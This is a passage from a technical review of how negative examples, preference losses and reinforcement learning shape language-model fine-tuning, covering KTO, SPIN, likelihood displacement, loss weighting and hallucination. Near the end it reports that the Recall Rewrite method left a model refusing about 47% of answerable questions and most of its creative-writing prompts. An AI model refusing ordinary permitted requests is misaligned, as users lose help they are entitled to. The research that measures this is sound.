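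The loss on an undesirable answer always lies between 0 and $\lambda_U$. The downward push is strongest, at $0.25\,\lambda_U \beta$, when $r$ equals $z_0$, and it weakens as $r$ moves away from $z_0$ in either direction. KTO therefore stops pushing down an answer that has become much less likely than under the reference model, and pushes only weakly on one that has become much more likely. The weak push on likely answers protects the model from mislabelled examples but leaves some stubborn mistakes largely uncorrected. In the tests reported in the paper that introduced it, KTO did as well as or better than methods that use pairs.

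SPIN, which Zixiang Chen and colleagues proposed in 2024, does not need labels. In each round, it uses the SFT target as the preferred answer and an answer from the current model as the rejected one. It then trains with a loss like DPO's, using the current model as the reference. This loss is logistic, so it stays above zero.

Like discriminative fine-tuning, SPIN does not check whether the sampled answers are wrong, and its expected first step in each round is also an ordinary SFT step, scaled by half of the loss's $\beta$. This is because all pairs have the same weight at the start of a round, and the downward pushes on answers sampled from the model cancel on average. SPIN applies a net push against the negatives only later in the round, when the model has moved away from the one that generated them. If the model's answers already follow the same distribution as the data at the start of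 a round, the expected first step is zero and the model has nothing more to learn from SPIN.

### Losses weighted by reward

When a program can check answers, each answer can be given a positive or negative reward $R$. Multiplying the answer's log-probability by $R$ then applies the reversed loss to every wrong answer. Le Roux and colleagues tested this on Llama 3 8B with school word problems. This naive method's accuracy dropped sharply as the model moved away from the one that had written the training answers. They argue that the usual safeguards, such as stopping early or penalising distance from the original model, work by partly ignoring the negative answers.

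Their own method tapers the push instead. If $\mu(y)$ is the probability with which the original model wrote answer $y$, the update is

$$\sum_{R(y) \ge 0} \mu(y)\, R(y)\, \nabla \log P(y) \; + \sum_{R(y) < 0} \mu(y)\, \min\!\left(\frac{P(y)}{\mu(y)},\, 1\right) R(y)\, \nabla \log P(y)$$

The tapered method applies the full SFT update to correct answers, even rare ones, but shrinks the update on a wrong answer once the model is less likely to write it than the original model was. On Llama 3 8B, the method kept improving after PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, had stopped, and it finished well ahead of DPO.

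The taper applies to whole answers, so it takes effect quickly on long ones. If training lowers the log-probability of a 200-token answer by only 0.01 per token, the weight falls to 14%. The taper prevents collapse, but the model may remain likely to write a close variant of the same mistake.

RIFT, Liu and colleagues' method, keeps the loss $-R \log P(y)$ for correct answers and uses $-R\,P(y)$ for wrong ones. With their reward of −0.2, the loss on a wrong answer stays between 0 and 0.2. The table compares how strongly four losses push down the logit of one negative token, leaving out the size of the reward. For the tapered column, the token's probability under the original model is taken to be 0.5.

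| Probability of negative token | Reversed cross-entropy | Unlikelihood | Tapered | Linear (RIFT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

For whole answers, the linear loss has a gradient scaled by $P(y)$, which is tiny for any long answer. As its formula is written, RIFT applies this loss to whole answers, so it would hardly train on long negatives. The tapered update avoids this problem because it divides by $\mu(y)$, which is just as small.

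Liu and colleagues sampled eight answers to each of 3,000 mathematics problems and compared RIFT with rejection sampling by average accuracy over seven benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | Rejection sampling | DPO | RIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 22.5 | 25.6 | 31.0 | 37.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 29.0 | 45.8 | 40.7 | 48.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 29.5 | 42.4 | 41.6 | 44.3 |

The comparison cannot show that the negative answers caused the gain, because RIFT also used one fifth of the learning rate used for rejection sampling and ran in different software. Running RIFT without the negative answers, and with everything else unchanged, would settle the question.

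### When the preferred answer loses probability too

Preference losses depend only on the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers, and training can widen this gap while making both answers less likely. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the preferred answer's probability.

The gradients give the condition for it. Let $g_+$ and $g_-$ be the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities, and $w$ the weight that the loss gives the pair. One small step changes the preferred answer's log-probability by

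$$\eta w \left( \lVert g_+ \rVert^2 - g_+ \cdot g_- \right)$$

For the earlier pair, whose gradients have lengths 2 and 3 and a cosine of 0.8, a preference update with $\eta w = 1$ lowers the log-probability of the preferred answer by 0.8 and that of the negative answer by 4.2. The loss falls because the gap between them widens by 3.4, even though the preferred answer becomes less likely.

Razin and colleagues derive a similar measure from the model's hidden embeddings, the vectors from which it computes its logits. Let $H_+$ and $H_-$ be the sums of these vectors over the positions of the preferred and rejected answers, respectively. Their CHES score is $H_+ \cdot H_- - \lVert H_+ \rVert^2$, and a higher score should mean more displacement. They trained models on groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, chosen by score. Preferred answers lost more probability in groups with higher scores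 and gained probability in the lowest-scoring groups. The difference in wording between the two answers, which earlier work had suggested as the cause, did not predict displacement.

The probability taken from a negative answer can go to answers that mean the opposite of the preferred one. A model computes each token's logit as the dot product of the hidden embedding and a vector for that token. Suppose the vectors are (2, 0) for "No", (3, 1) for "Never" and (−2, 0) for "Yes", and training prefers "No" over "Never". An update moves the hidden embedding along the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector, which is (−1, −1). A step of half that difference changes the logit of "No" by −1, "Never" by −2 and "Yes" by +1, so probability moves to "Yes".

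| | "No" (preferred) | "Never" (rejected) | "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| After | 0.53 | 0.01 | 0.46 |

The loss measures only how many times as likely "No" is as "Never", and that ratio rose from 17 to 46. In this example, "Never" differs from "No" partly because it is a stronger negation, so moving the model away from "Never" also moves it towards "Yes".

Razin and colleagues found the same pattern in real models. They used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement, ran SFT on the preferred tokens, and then applied DPO to a single prompt. The table gives averages over ten prompts, at the point of greatest decline.

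| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred token | Opposing tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.03 | None |

In the last row, the fall was harmless because the probability moved to variants such as lowercase "yes". Razin and colleagues suggest that displacement is often harmless in general instruction training, since preference methods improve models there.

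DPO training meant only to teach two models to refuse unsafe requests made them refuse less often. Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote two answers to each of a set of unsafe prompts. Refusals were marked as better, with a reward model breaking ties, and the models were then trained on these pairs. The refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. In more than 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals, so DPO kept lowering the probability of one refusal relative to another.

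Adding an SFT term on the preferred answers prevented the decline. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised the refusal rate further. Training on pairs with human labels and answers from various models did not cause displacement either.

These experiments show that using on-policy data is not always enough to prevent harm. Sampling negatives from the model keeps them from being very unlikely, which should reduce squeezing. But the refusals were also on-policy, and they still caused harm because the pairs were too similar.

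### What negative updates do over a whole run

Squeezing and displacement are effects of single steps, and Wang and colleagues, in their study of negative learning, ask whether they add up to a consistent direction. Their method, endpoint probing, starts from the finished model. They record the answers it gives to held-out prompts, go back to earlier checkpoints, and test whether the update at each one would make those final answers more likely. The score is

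$$\delta = \nabla L_{\text{end}} \cdot \nabla L$$

where $L_{\text{end}}$ is the cross-entropy loss on the final answers and $L$ is the training loss. A positive score means that the update moves the model towards its eventual answers. Gradients add, so the score separates into a part from positive updates and a part from negative ones.

| Training | Models | Positive updates | Negative updates |
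|---|---|---|---|
| Negative only (NPO) | Llama 3.2, 1B and 3B | None | Towards the final answers throughout |
| DPO, prompts like the training data | Pythia-2.8B | Towards | No clear effect |
| DPO, prompts from another dataset | Pythia-2.8B, Qwen3-1.7B | Towards, later away | Away, later towards |
| PPO | Pythia-2.8B, Qwen3-1.7B | Towards | Away |
| GRPO | Gemma4-E4B | Towards | Mostly away |

NPO is an unlearning method that lowers an answer's probability less strongly once that answer has become rare. Wang and colleagues used it to make models forget invented facts. Its scores are positive partly by construction, because only negative updates move the model, so together they must lead to wherever it ends up. It is more informative that the score was positive at every checkpoint, which means the model did not wander along the way.

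In DPO, an update could move the model away from the final answers without harming it. Wang and colleagues removed the negative updates early in training, when those updates had a negative score, and in a separate run removed the positive updates late in training. Both changes lowered the model's win rate. They conclude that each kind of update restrains the other.

One suggestion is that in PPO and GRPO, where the model learns from answers it has just generated, negative updates sustain exploration by keeping the model from settling too early. The scores are consistent with this, but also with a more mundane explanation. Rejected answers come from the same model as the final answers and share much of their wording, so lowering the probability of the rejected answers would tend to lower that of the final ones, whether or not the model explores anything useful.

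Wang and colleagues then varied the weight of negative updates during training and improved on standard DPO, PPO and GRPO in every comparison, over three runs each. Their schedule for DPO moves gradually from positive updates to negative ones. This fits the reversal in the table but seems to conflict with the finding that removing early negative updates did harm. The schedule also doubles the initial weight of positive updates, which may offset that harm.

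### Which negative answers teach most

Mistakes that resemble correct answers seem to be the most useful negatives. In *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, Hamdan and Yuret (2025) studied multiple-choice questions with a method that scores each option by the ratio between its likelihood after training on right answers and its likelihood after training on wrong ones. Plausible wrong answers had more influence than other wrong answers. During a critical phase of training, each negative example improved accuracy far more than a positive example did under SFT. Training on right answers alone did not significantly lower the likelihood of plausible wrong ones.

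This agrees with the gradients. A near miss usually has a high probability under the model, so lowering that probability frees a useful amount for other answers and causes little squeezing. A nonsense answer already has almost no probability, so lowering it further frees very little.

Di and colleagues tried to generate near misses for mathematics. They used reinforcement learning to train a model to reach wrong answers through well-formed reasoning, rewarding it for correct format, a wrong result and a high score from a model that judges quality. They then ran DPO on three models already trained with reinforcement learning, taking the rejected answers either from this generator or from ordinary failed attempts. Their printed averages, including those quoted earlier for SFT on incorrect solutions, divide the sum of seven benchmark scores by eight, so the averages below divide by seven instead.

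| Model | Before DPO | DPO with ordinary failures | DPO with plausible failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 45.1 | 44.4 | 45.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 36.7 | 32.3 | 37.4 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 28.0 | 27.4 | 28.3 |

Using plausible failures as negatives worked better than using ordinary ones on all three models, but it improved on the starting models by only 0.3 to 0.6 points, less than the 2.03% that the abstract claims. The results are better evidence that poor negatives make a model worse than that good ones bring large gains.

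The advice to use near misses can be reconciled with the finding that similar pairs cause displacement. The refusal pairs were similar because both answers were acceptable, so the label on the rejected one carried little information about safety. With "It is Canberra" and "It is Sydney", the labels mark a real error even though the answers look alike. A developer can look for pairs like these and still check their CHES scores, since answers with similar wording do not necessarily score high.

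## How much of the advantage of later training comes from negative answers

Models that go through preference optimisation or reinforcement learning after SFT usually beat models that stop at SFT. Negative answers are an obvious explanation, but later training usually differs from SFT in several ways at once:

- It lowers the probability of negative answers.
- It often uses on-policy data (the model's own answers).
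- A checker or reward model judges those answers, which may add information.
- Its loss gives different weights to likely and unlikely tokens.

To measure the effect of negative answers, an experiment has to change them and keep the other three the same.

### Only successes or only failures

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, come closest to measuring how much of the advantage comes from wrong answers. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 7,500 training problems in MATH. The model wrote eight answers to each problem, and a program checked the final results. One run used only the correct answers and raised their probability. Another used only the wrong answers and lowered theirs. A third used both, but gave correct answers a tenth of the weight of wrong ones.

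The researchers then had each model answer each test problem 256 times. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved in one try and in at least one of 256 tries. AIME 2025 and AMC23 are small sets of American competition problems.

| Training | MATH, 1 try | MATH, 256 | AIME, 1 try | AIME, 256 | AMC, 1 try | AMC, 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
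| Successes only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| Failures only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
| Both, weighted | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 | 62.0 | 97.5 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 | 62.0 | 97.5 |

The model trained only on failures improved by 12.5 points on MATH, and the model trained only on successes improved almost as much. The model trained on the weighted mixture scored 2.5 points higher on MATH than the model trained only on successes, but 1.0 point lower on AIME and 0.6 lower on AMC. On a single try, then, adding negative answers improved little on training with correct answers alone.

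Negative answers matter more when the model gets many tries. With only four tries per problem on MATH, a model trained on successes alone already scored lower than the untrained model, at 81.6% against 83.7%. Training on failures alone preserved the untrained model's score of 96.9% at 256 tries. The differences on AIME look larger, but the results rest on 30 problems, so the gap between 46.7% and 53.3% is two problems.

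The contrast was sharper with Qwen3-4B. This model can reason at length before answering, but the researchers trained and tested it with that mode off. Training on failures brought its single-try score on MATH to 94.0%, close to the 94.5% it reaches with the reasoning mode on. GRPO did about as well. Training on successes did not improve the model and lowered its scores on MATH and AMC.

### Why the two runs should have been the same

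If training used every possible answer instead of a sample, successes and failures would produce identical updates. The successes-only loss is minus the total probability of right answers, and the failures-only loss is the total probability of wrong ones. These totals sum to one, so

$$L_{\text{failures}} = P(\text{wrong}) = 1 - P(\text{right}) = 1 + L_{\text{successes}}$$

The two losses differ by a constant, so they have the same gradient. More generally, adding a constant to every reward does not change the expected update when a model trains on fresh answers of its own, a fact that Le Roux and colleagues describe as well known.

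In the earlier example, the model chose between the right token "9" (probability 0.30), the wrong token "11" (0.60) and another wrong token (0.10). The table shows the logit changes from each possible draw, multiplied by the chance of that draw.

| Token drawn | Change for "9" | Change for "11" | Change for other token |
|---|---|---|---|
| "9", a success | +0.21 | −0.18 | −0.03 |
| "11", a failure | +0.18 | −0.24 | +0.06 |
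| Other token, a failure | +0.03 | +0.06 | −0.09 |
| Both failures added | +0.21 | −0.18 | −0.03 |

The experiment's results must therefore come from the ways real training departs from this average. One is the noise in a small sample. Suppose a model always solves a problem, using either of two methods with a probability of 0.5 each. Failures-only training has no examples to train on, so the model doesn't change. Successes-only training still raises the probability of whichever method the model happens to use. One step of size 1 moves the probabilities to 0.73 and 0.27, which makes the favoured method more likely to be sampled and raised again. The expected change in the logits is zero at every step, but the random changes tend to leave one method dominant.

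Zhu and colleagues likewise point out that training only on failures stops once the model no longer makes mistakes. Consistent with this, they found that the entropy of the model's predictions stayed close to its original level with failures only but fell quickly with successes only.

Answer length may also matter. The published loss divides each answer's update by its number of tokens, so training on successes only is no longer equivalent to training on failures only. For fresh answers, the expected successes-only update equals the expected failures-only update plus a push towards shorter answers. This could explain why training on successes failed to bring out Qwen3-4B's ability to reason at length. Plotting answer length during training would test this.

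Failures-only training also avoided the quick collapse that the reversed loss causes on a fixed dataset, because the model wrote fresh answers throughout. But performance still declined after hundreds of updates. The weighted mixture did not have this problem, and Zhu and colleagues suggest that stable training may need some correct answers. They also warn that they tested only Qwen models, which are unusually strong at reasoning before any such training.

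### Removing the failures from stored answers

With a fixed set of answers, successes and failures are no longer interchangeable, so removing the failures changes the objective. Le Roux and colleagues tested the effect of removing them on Llama 3 8B, from a different model family. The model wrote 16 answers to each of 7,473 school word problems. The researchers trained it once on all the answers and once on only the correct ones, using their tapered method, which weakens the push on a wrong answer as it becomes less likely. Training was stable in both cases, but accuracy was substantially lower without the wrong answers. Most of the benefit of keeping them came on hard problems, where they reduced the number of test questions that the model rarely or never answered correctly.

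Deleting wrong answers also shortens training. About a third of the stored answers were wrong, so a single pass without them has fewer updates. A later experiment partly addresses this by drawing up to 50,000 answers for each round of training. Training on both correct and wrong answers still led to faster learning than training on correct ones alone.

Le Roux and colleagues also varied the balance between the two kinds. They subtracted a constant $c$ from rewards of +1 and −1, which changes the effective share of correct answers from $p$ to

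$$\tilde{p} = \frac{p(1-c)}{1 + (1-2p)c}$$

If half the answers are correct and $c = 0.7$, a correct answer has a weight of 0.3 and a wrong one has a weight of 1.7, so the effective share of correct answers is 15%. Accuracy peaked at an effective share of 10–20%, whether the dataset contained 10% or 50% correct answers. Accuracy fell markedly once the effective share passed 50%.

This is close to the balance that worked for Zhu and colleagues. If 63% of a model's answers are right and each counts for a tenth as much as a wrong one, right answers also make up about 15% of the total weight. In another test, Le Roux and colleagues kept only one correct answer per problem out of 64 attempts and filled the rest of the dataset with wrong ones. Accuracy on the word problems reached 79.6%, compared with 75.4% when they sampled answers uniformly. The same method worked less well in early rounds on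 MATH, where the model had few correct answers.

Before these experiments, researchers had debated whether the advantage of later training came from negative answers or from on-policy data. Le Roux and colleagues cite Tajwar and colleagues' 2024 work as part of the growing evidence that negative examples make learning more efficient. But Tajwar and colleagues also argued that on-policy training has a separate advantage when the answers a reward model rates most highly lie outside the preference data.

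### Fresh answers and a judge

Preference optimisation can work better with answers newly generated by the model than with a fixed set, even when both include negative answers. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* reports an experiment on summarisation with Pythia models. Two runs started from the same SFT model and used the same DPO loss, settings and number of updates. The first trained on a fixed set of human preference pairs. In the second, the model wrote 25 new summaries per prompt, and a reward model picked the best and worst as a pair. With GPT-4o as judge, the second run did better by roughly 10 to 12 percentage points.

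Both runs had a rejected answer in every pair, so the presence of negative answers does not explain the gap. The gap could still come from differences in how useful those answers were, since the fresh pairs contained the model's own worst summaries, and training the model to make these less likely may help more than doing the same with summaries from other sources.

The gap is puzzling because the reward model was trained on the same human preferences as the first run. Neither passing data through a reward model nor sampling from the language model can add information about what people prefer. The paper proves that the two routes reach the same optimum if the reward model and the language model can represent the same set of reward functions and training is exact. The proof needs some further conditions when a reference model is involved.

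The paper's preferred explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. From a few successful routes through a maze, a learner can work out that a good route reaches the exit without crossing a wall. To learn the route directly from examples, it has to learn which way to turn in every cell. Similarly, a modest number of preferences may be enough to train a decent judge, and reinforcement learning can then search for answers that the judge rates highly.

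If this explanation is right, the gap should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. The researchers tested this first with summaries of only two words, where fresh pairs gained about one percentage point at most. They then used a score that measured overlap with a particular human summary, and fresh pairs gained nothing. To judge well by that score, a model would need the human summary, which it could then simply write out. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for the fresh pairs hardly helped, which counts against the idea that the extra samples make optimisation easier.

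Other researchers attribute more of the advantage to the fresh answers themselves. Yunhao Tang and colleagues concluded in 2024, after rejecting several alternative explanations, that feedback is more useful on answers the model is likely to write. Training on such answers might also cause less forgetting. If a model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, training on a token it samples itself raises that token's logit by 0.46 on average. Training on a human answer that uses the third token raises its logit by 0.9. Smaller changes should disturb less of what the model already knows, whether or not the training includes wrong answers.

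*RLSR* (Wang, Wong and Belkin, 2025) reports results that fit this idea. The researchers used ordinary SFT data for reinforcement learning, rewarding each of the model's answers for how similar in meaning it was to the human one. On Llama-3.1-8B with one dataset, SFT lowered the score on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, from 33.0 to 23.1, while reinforcement learning left it at 32.7. SFT improved more on a programming test, to 44.5 compared with 40.2 for reinforcement learning. But the learning rate for SFT was 30 times as high, which could account for much of the drop on MMLU-Pro.

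On-policy data did not prevent losses in Zhu and colleagues' experiment either. They trained the model only on its own correct answers, and it still became less likely to solve a problem at least once in many tries.

The title of a 2025 paper by Chu and colleagues, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, has become a slogan. Comparing SFT with reinforcement learning changes several of the candidate causes at once, so it cannot show which one matters. The slogan is also too broad, because the results of SFT depend heavily on how the loss weights each token.

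### The weight on improbable tokens

Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, improved SFT greatly without negative answers, on-policy data or a judge. They attribute much of its poor generalisation to the logarithm in cross-entropy, which puts the most weight on target tokens that the model considers unlikely. They replaced it with a family of losses on the target token's probability $p$:

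$$f^{\alpha}(p) = \frac{1 - p^{\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

As $\alpha$ approaches zero, this loss becomes the usual $-\log p$. A training step raises the target's logit by $p^{\alpha}(1-p)$ times the step size. For a target token with probability 0.01, this factor is 0.99 under cross-entropy but only 0.0099 with $\alpha = 1$. For a token with probability 0.9, the two factors are nearly equal, at 0.10 and 0.09.

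The linear loss, with $\alpha = 1$, should help if unlikely tokens in the data are mostly errors or one writer's quirks. To check this, the researchers also kept the logarithm but ignored every target token with a probability below 0.2. The table gives average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems after training on the same worked solutions.

| Model | Before SFT | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy, unlikely tokens ignored | Linear loss |
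|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.9 | 6.5 | 10.3 | 10.6 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.5 | 11.1 | 18.7 | 19.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.0 | 17.0 | 32.0 | 32.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.2 | 22.7 | 38.2 | 36.5 |

Standard SFT barely improved the two Qwen models, while ignoring unlikely tokens or using a linear loss added about 14 to 16 points more. The two changes worked about equally well, which is good evidence that the unlikely tokens were the problem. A researcher who compared reinforcement learning only with standard SFT could easily credit negative answers with a gain that better weighting would also have produced.

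In the 9.11 example, the linear loss on the target "9" changes the three logits by +0.21, −0.18 and −0.03. These are the same as the average changes from training on successes alone or on failures alone. SFT with a linear loss therefore makes the same expected update as reinforcement learning when a question has only one right answer, consisting of a single token. The updates differ for long answers, where many different texts can be right and SFT never trains on the model's own mistakes.

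The best loss depends on the model's prior knowledge of the task. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave the tokens in the mathematics solutions an average probability of 0.81. For a set of medical questions, the average was about 0.5, and the linear loss and cross-entropy performed about equally well. For puzzles with letters drawn out of keyboard characters, the average was about 0.01, and cross-entropy performed better. A model with no useful knowledge of a task has to learn from tokens to which it gives low probability, and the linear loss nearly ignores those tokens.

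The linear loss may also have a drawback that average accuracy doesn't show. It weights tokens the same way as Dynamic Fine-Tuning, which made about 70% of a model's plausible alternatives very unlikely in the measurements described earlier. A model trained this way might do better with one try but worse with many, as the model trained only on successes did.

### When better SFT replaces a stage of reinforcement learning

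The choice of SFT data can matter as much as the loss. *Is Next-Chunk Reasoning RL Really Better than SFT?* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studies how to train on short worked solutions that leave out most of the reasoning. In one recent approach, the model writes its own reasoning before the next piece of a solution and is rewarded for predicting that piece well. Earlier papers reported that this beats SFT on the same text, but SFT was a weak baseline because training on short solutions alone disrupts a model's tendency to reason at length.

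Tang and colleagues added a stronger SFT baseline, which mixed 421,000 short solutions with 152,000 long reasoning traces in a single stage. All models then went through the same final stage of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Mixed SFT ended with an average of 67.4 on six sets of competition problems, compared with 64.2 and 63.6 for two versions of the reward-based approach. It also used less than a sixtieth of their computing time. Adding a reward-based stage between mixed SFT and the final stage did not help.

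SFT replaced only the earlier stage of reinforcement learning. Mixed SFT had the worst average of all the methods on nine benchmarks before the final stage (27.5) and the best after it (61.1). The final stage used GRPO, which learns from failures as well as successes, so the result doesn't show that a model can do without negative answers. Tang and colleagues attribute the low initial score mainly to a clash between the two answer formats, which the final stage repaired, so some of the 33.6-point rise came from fixing the format.

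The order of the SFT data also mattered. When the model trained on the short solutions first and the long traces second, it scored about 51.7 on the six problem sets. The second stage had partly overwritten what the model learned in the first. Mixing the data avoided this forgetting between SFT rounds without any on-policy answers.

In the reward-based approach, the model's answers became short and repetitive. In one test, the researchers gave positive updates less weight than negative ones and skipped some problems that the model already solved easily. This kept its answers varied, as Zhu and colleagues' results would suggest, but final accuracy was slightly lower on every benchmark the researchers compared.

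### What a clean comparison would hold fixed

None of these experiments isolates negative answers completely, though some come close.

| Experiment | Intended change | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Successes, failures or both | Number of answers per update, effect of answer length |
| Le Roux and colleagues | Wrong answers kept or deleted | Number of updates in the main test |
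| *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* | Fixed or fresh pairs | Who ranked the answers, quality of the negatives |
| Li and colleagues | Weight of each target token | None of the other three causes |
| Tang and colleagues | SFT or reinforcement learning before the final stage | Source of answers, reward, amount of text covered |
| Wang and colleagues | SFT or reinforcement learning on the same data | Source of answers, reward, learning rate, software |

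Combining results from different papers doesn't solve the problem, because the same model can score very differently in two test set-ups. Before any training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 63.2% of MATH in Zhu and colleagues' tests, but only 40.4% of a 500-problem set drawn from MATH in Li and colleagues' tests. That difference is larger than most gains from training.

A cleaner experiment would start every run from the same model and use the same problems, checker and number of updates. It would compare training on successes alone with training on successes and failures together, first on stored answers and then on fresh ones. Doing these four runs once with cross-entropy and once with a linear loss on the correct answers would make eight runs in total. The researchers would need to tune the learning rate separately for each run and avoid dividing updates by answer length. They would report results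 for one try and for many, and test unrelated skills to measure forgetting.

The experiment would also need an ordinary SFT run on the worked solutions that come with the problems. Zhu and colleagues did not include one, so their results only show what failures add to reinforcement learning on a model's own successes. Failures may add more or less to SFT on human answers.

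## What the limitation means for honesty and safety

Example answers can teach a model to write "I don't know" or to refuse a dangerous request. They are less suited to teaching it when to do so, because a target answer does not show where the boundary is. For honesty, the boundary is between what the model has learned and what it would have to make up.

### Training on answers the model does not know

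In a 2023 talk, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued that SFT can teach a model to invent answers even if every target answer is true. The Decoder describes one of his examples, which asks for the name of the Han Solo spin-off film and has the target answer "Solo". This pair teaches a model that learned about the film in pretraining to report what it learned, but it teaches a model that didn't to produce a film title anyway. Conversely, a target of "I don't know" teaches a model that has learned the title to withhold it. The people who write the answers usually can't tell whether the model has learned the fact.

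Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, argues that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) alone is not enough. He mentions the learning-theory case for negative feedback, but his main argument concerns questions that a model must answer from memory. If the model doesn't know the answer it is trained to give, SFT either makes it memorise that question and answer, which helps little, or teaches it to make things up in general. In reinforcement learning, made-up answers usually score badly, so in the long run the model should learn to rely on what it knows or abstain.

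In a comment on Goldberg's essay, a reader objected that OpenAI's InstructGPT paper had found fewer hallucinations after SFT than after reinforcement learning. But that comparison covered tasks such as summarising a supplied text, and Goldberg's argument does not apply to those tasks.

We can tell from the loss that a training step makes "Solo" more likely after that question, but only an experiment can show whether the model also becomes more willing to guess on other questions.

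### Experiments on guessing

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested what a fine-tuned model does with questions it can't answer. They expected it to fall back on a blind guess, the single distribution over answers with the lowest average loss on the unfamiliar training examples. Under cross-entropy, that distribution matches how often each target answer occurs among those examples. If half of the unfamiliar multiple-choice questions have the answer B and half have C, guessing B or C with equal probability gives a loss of 0.69, compared with 1.39 for guessing evenly among four letters.

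When the unfamiliar training questions had only B and C as answers, Llama 2 7B's predictions on unfamiliar test questions moved towards an even split between B and C. The model still favoured the right letter on familiar questions.

They then trained three models on TriviaQA, a set of short factual questions. The first was trained on the true answer to every question, and it gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. The second was trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions, and it gave that answer more often as the test questions became less familiar. The third had just as many "I don't know" targets, but they were assigned to questions at random, and how often it abstained did not depend on how familiar a question was.

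These results support the guessing argument but contradict the claim that only reinforcement learning can solve the problem. SFT taught the second model to abstain in the right places without using wrong answers as targets or penalizing them. But the researchers first had to find out what the model didn't know by sampling 12 answers to each question and counting the wrong ones. They used those counts to decide where to put "I don't know" in the training data.

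Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, apply the same idea to ordinary instruction data, where one answer may contain many facts. Their method, Recall Rewrite, works as follows:

1. A stronger model splits each target answer into separate claims and writes five questions about each claim that requires knowledge.
2. The base model answers each question twice.
3. The software keeps a claim if at least two of the questions receive an answer that supports it and no more than two receive one that contradicts it.
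4. The stronger model rewrites the target without the other claims, or turns it into a refusal if too little remains.

In one experiment, Qwen3-4B was trained on 3,468 conversations and asked for biographies of 500 people. After standard SFT, it declined four times and made 5,061 supported claims, 36% of the total. After Recall Rewrite, it declined 252 times and made 2,561 supported claims, 56.2% of the total. Unsupported claims fell from about 9,000 to about 2,000, while supported claims roughly halved.

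A further experiment kept the number of refusals in the training data at 302 and changed only which claims the other 1,777 answers contained. The model declined to write 214 biographies when those answers contained only known claims, 13 when they contained equal numbers of known and unknown claims, and four when they contained only unknown claims. The refusals therefore had little effect unless the other answers contained only known claims. Replacing half of the known claims with unknown ones lowered the share of supported claims from 51.8% to 39.5%, about as much as replacing all of them, which lowered it to 39.1%.

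Recall Rewrite also made the model too cautious. On a test that mixes real questions with ones about invented things, it refused 79% of the questions about invented things, up from 51% after standard SFT. But it also refused about 47% of the answerable questions, up from about 24%, as calculated from the published precision and recall. It refused 30 of the 541 prompts in IFEval, and most of those 30 were requests for creative writing.

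### Forgetting as a separate cause of false answers

Some of the errors that researchers attribute to guessing may be facts that the model knew before fine-tuning and then lost. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, fine-tuned a Google model, PaLM 2-S, on mixtures of known and unknown facts. They counted a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer in many attempts with different worked examples in the prompt. The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Across their runs, a simple formula predicted accuracy on new questions:

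$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Here $k$ and $u$ are the numbers of known and unknown facts that the model has learned to reproduce, each divided by the size of the dataset. If half of the facts are unknown, a model that has learned all the known ones and a tenth of the unknown ones would score about 40.1%, and after learning everything it would score 36.4%. Stopping training early therefore avoided most of the harm, and at that point the unknown examples made almost no difference to accuracy.

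Much of the damage was to facts that the base model had recalled reliably. Accuracy on questions about those facts was 95.6% with early stopping and 55.8% after 50 passes when the training data contained only unknown facts. A habit of guessing doesn't readily explain this, since the base model could already answer those questions without guessing.

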